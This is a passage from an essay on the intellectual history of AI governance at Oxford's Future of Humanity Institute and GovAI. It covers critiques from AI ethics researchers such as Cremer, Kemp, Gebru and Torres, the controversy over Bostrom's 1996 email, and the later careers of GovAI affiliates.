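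In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to judge how 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics dealt with the other field. The model labelled 95.4 per cent "disengagement". Most papers on a narrow subject wouldn't mention the other field, and that alone could earn the label, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a snub. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field without much engagement, 59 tried to connect the two and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, and safety papers were more likely to try to connect the two.

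GovAI's work does not fit neatly into either field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted everything in the AIES proceedings as ethics, which would include the windfall clause paper and Shevlane and Dafoe's paper on publishing dangerous research. None of these studies counted citations to GovAI's work, so they are not evidence of what either field thought of it.

In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the idea of a fight between the two fields over a fixed pool of attention and money rests mostly on misunderstandings. He would rather both groups opposed the people who want to speed up AI. The two groups were in contact in December 2020, when GovAI helped organise a workshop on the broader impacts of AI research. The speakers included Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and Cathy O'Neil, all prominent critics of biased systems. Gebru later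 co-wrote one of the harshest attacks on FHI's intellectual tradition.

### Method and democracy

An earlier attack came from inside FHI, where Carla Zoe Cremer worked. Her co-author, Luke Kemp of CSER, had written with GovAI's affiliates about international institutions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued for separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of what the future should contain. Cremer and Kemp (2024) developed the argument in a book chapter in *Democratising Risk*.

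"Democratising Risk" (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised the "techno-utopian approach", its term for a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanism values the chance to become something more than human. Total utilitarianism seeks the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who might otherwise never exist. Strong longtermism makes the far future an overwhelming moral priority. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, though most people would surely not group the two together.

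Cremer and Kemp also thought the method was crude. Researchers listed hazards and asked which could kill everyone, and in Cremer and Kemp's view this favoured dangers with a dramatic story, such as AI, over better-documented ones, such as climate change. Disaster researchers also ask who is exposed, how vulnerable those people are and whether the response could make things worse. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption can be a catastrophe if it hits infrastructure that everyone depends on.

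Critics worried most about how governments might respond to warnings of extinction. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they then kept, and extinction is the largest emergency they could invoke. Critics cited Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance as one example of a worrying response. They also objected that a small group at a few elite universities, with wealthy backers, should not decide which risks everyone else runs. They asked why the field so rarely considered stopping a dangerous technology, since governments had restrained weather warfare by treaty in the 1970s. That question looks even stronger given the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown in 2026.

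Cremer and Kemp conceded that a moral view isn't false just because few people hold it, and that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. Much of the research could therefore be justified on a different ethical basis. Their democratic remedy also has a gap, because people who are not yet born cannot take part in a citizens' assembly, and the public might choose more risk.

Cremer and Kemp's critique applies much more to some of the governance papers than to others. It is strongest against Bostrom's surveillance proposal and the paper on superintelligence that he wrote with Dafoe and Flynn, which treated fast technological progress as desirable. It applies to Dafoe's agenda mainly because of his choice of extreme risks, though he put AI-enabled tyranny first on his list of catastrophes and was willing to consider an agency that could stop AI projects. It hardly applies to the formula for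 software flaws, whose soundness doesn't depend on one's view of transhumanism. Zhang and Dafoe even collected some of the evidence about public opinion that Cremer and Kemp wanted, although surveying people is very different from letting them decide.

### Intellectual roots and Bostrom's email

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticized a group of ideologies they call "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence has its roots in the eugenics movement. They also argue that discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building it, and that talk of "safety" helps companies escape responsibility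 for present harm. Torres claims in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that little of what is happening in AI makes sense without the concept of TESCREAL.

Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, and FHI's early work was on human enhancement.

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the label picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when many people worry about AI without being transhumanists. Most of them also think the danger is fairly likely and fairly near, so their concern doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. On this view, the dispute with Torres is mostly about facts, because if AI might kill everyone within 30 years,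 it deserves attention under almost any moral theory. The magazine that published both Brennan's essay and Ough's takes money from Open Philanthropy.

Brennan is right that an idea's origins cannot show it to be false. But origins can help explain what researchers overlook, and here the critics have a point about the governance papers as well as about FHI. For example, the malicious use report gives little attention to fake pornography, and the agenda covers only the technical side of Google's racist photo labels. Neither omission required anyone to believe in eugenics, since people who rank problems by their worst possible outcome can easily overlook an ordinary injustice.

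Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. Bostrom published it himself because he had learned it was about to become public, and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. In his 2023 apology he completely repudiated the email and called unequal access to education, food and health care deeply unfair. But he wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Critics took the email and the apology as proof of their case about eugenics, and one former FHI researcher told Ough the apology was "insensitive". Oxford later told Bostrom that it considered the apology sincere.

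The affair hurt FHI's reputation, but it has little bearing on the governance papers, most of which Bostrom did not write. Their omissions are a much better basis for judging them.

### Who defined AI governance

FHI said in its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, that it had been "involved in the germination" of several ideas, including AI governance. That is fair, but it would be an overstatement to say that Oxford defined the field, because at least three other accounts of the field came out before Dafoe's agenda.

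In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Brundage, who later led the malicious use report, and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson argued that governments already had an AI policy, made up of scattered laws and spending decisions, and that the task was to make it better informed and more coherent. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), the law professor Ryan Calo listed the policy issues as justice, the use of force, safety, privacy and power, and the effects on jobs and taxes. He feared that attention to an AI apocalypse would distract policymakers from more immediate harms. In *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), Gasser and Almeida divided governance into a technical layer of data and standards, an ethical layer of principles, and a social and legal layer of norms and legislation.

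Dafoe's version instead centred on AI systems far more powerful than any in existence, and on the rivalry between the states and companies that might build them. Both kinds of definition have counterparts in current law. The European Union's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, would fit easily on Calo's list, while its extra duties for the most capable models are closer to Dafoe's concerns. Oxford played a large part in shaping the second approach and a much smaller part in shaping the first.

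Even GovAI's own teaching relied heavily on other people's work. Zwetsloot (2018), in *Syllabus*, turned a two-week course at Yale into a reading list on AI and international security. Three of the nine introductory texts came from FHI or its collaborators, and the others included work from Harvard, the Congressional Research Service and the Center for a New American Security. He assigned Garfinkel and Dafoe on the offence-defence balance alongside two classics of international relations from 1978 and 1998. He warned that the readings were heavily skewed towards a Western perspective. Because Zwetsloot had ties to Oxford, his syllabus is weaker evidence of influence than one by someone without such ties would be.

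GovAI accepted only about 2 per cent of applicants to its summer fellowship in 2019. This competition shows that people wanted to enter the field, but it might also mean that they had few other ways in.

By 2020 GovAI's affiliates included people at OpenAI, DeepMind, GitHub and CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Leung worked at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in American government offices. Helen Toner, an affiliate, joined OpenAI's board and in 2023 voted to remove Sam Altman. Ding and Zhang became professors in the United States.

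This is a remarkable list for such a small group, and it fits Dafoe's guess that most of the value would come from people rather than papers. But it somewhat overstates GovAI's effect. Several affiliates already had careers elsewhere, and anyone who can get into a programme that accepts 2 per cent of applicants will probably do well without it. Open Philanthropy also funded CSET and Horizon, so some of these moves were between organisations with the same funder. Leung's case is the most convincing, because she wrote her Oxford doctorate on how states gain control of new technologies and then worked for a state that was trying to gain such control.
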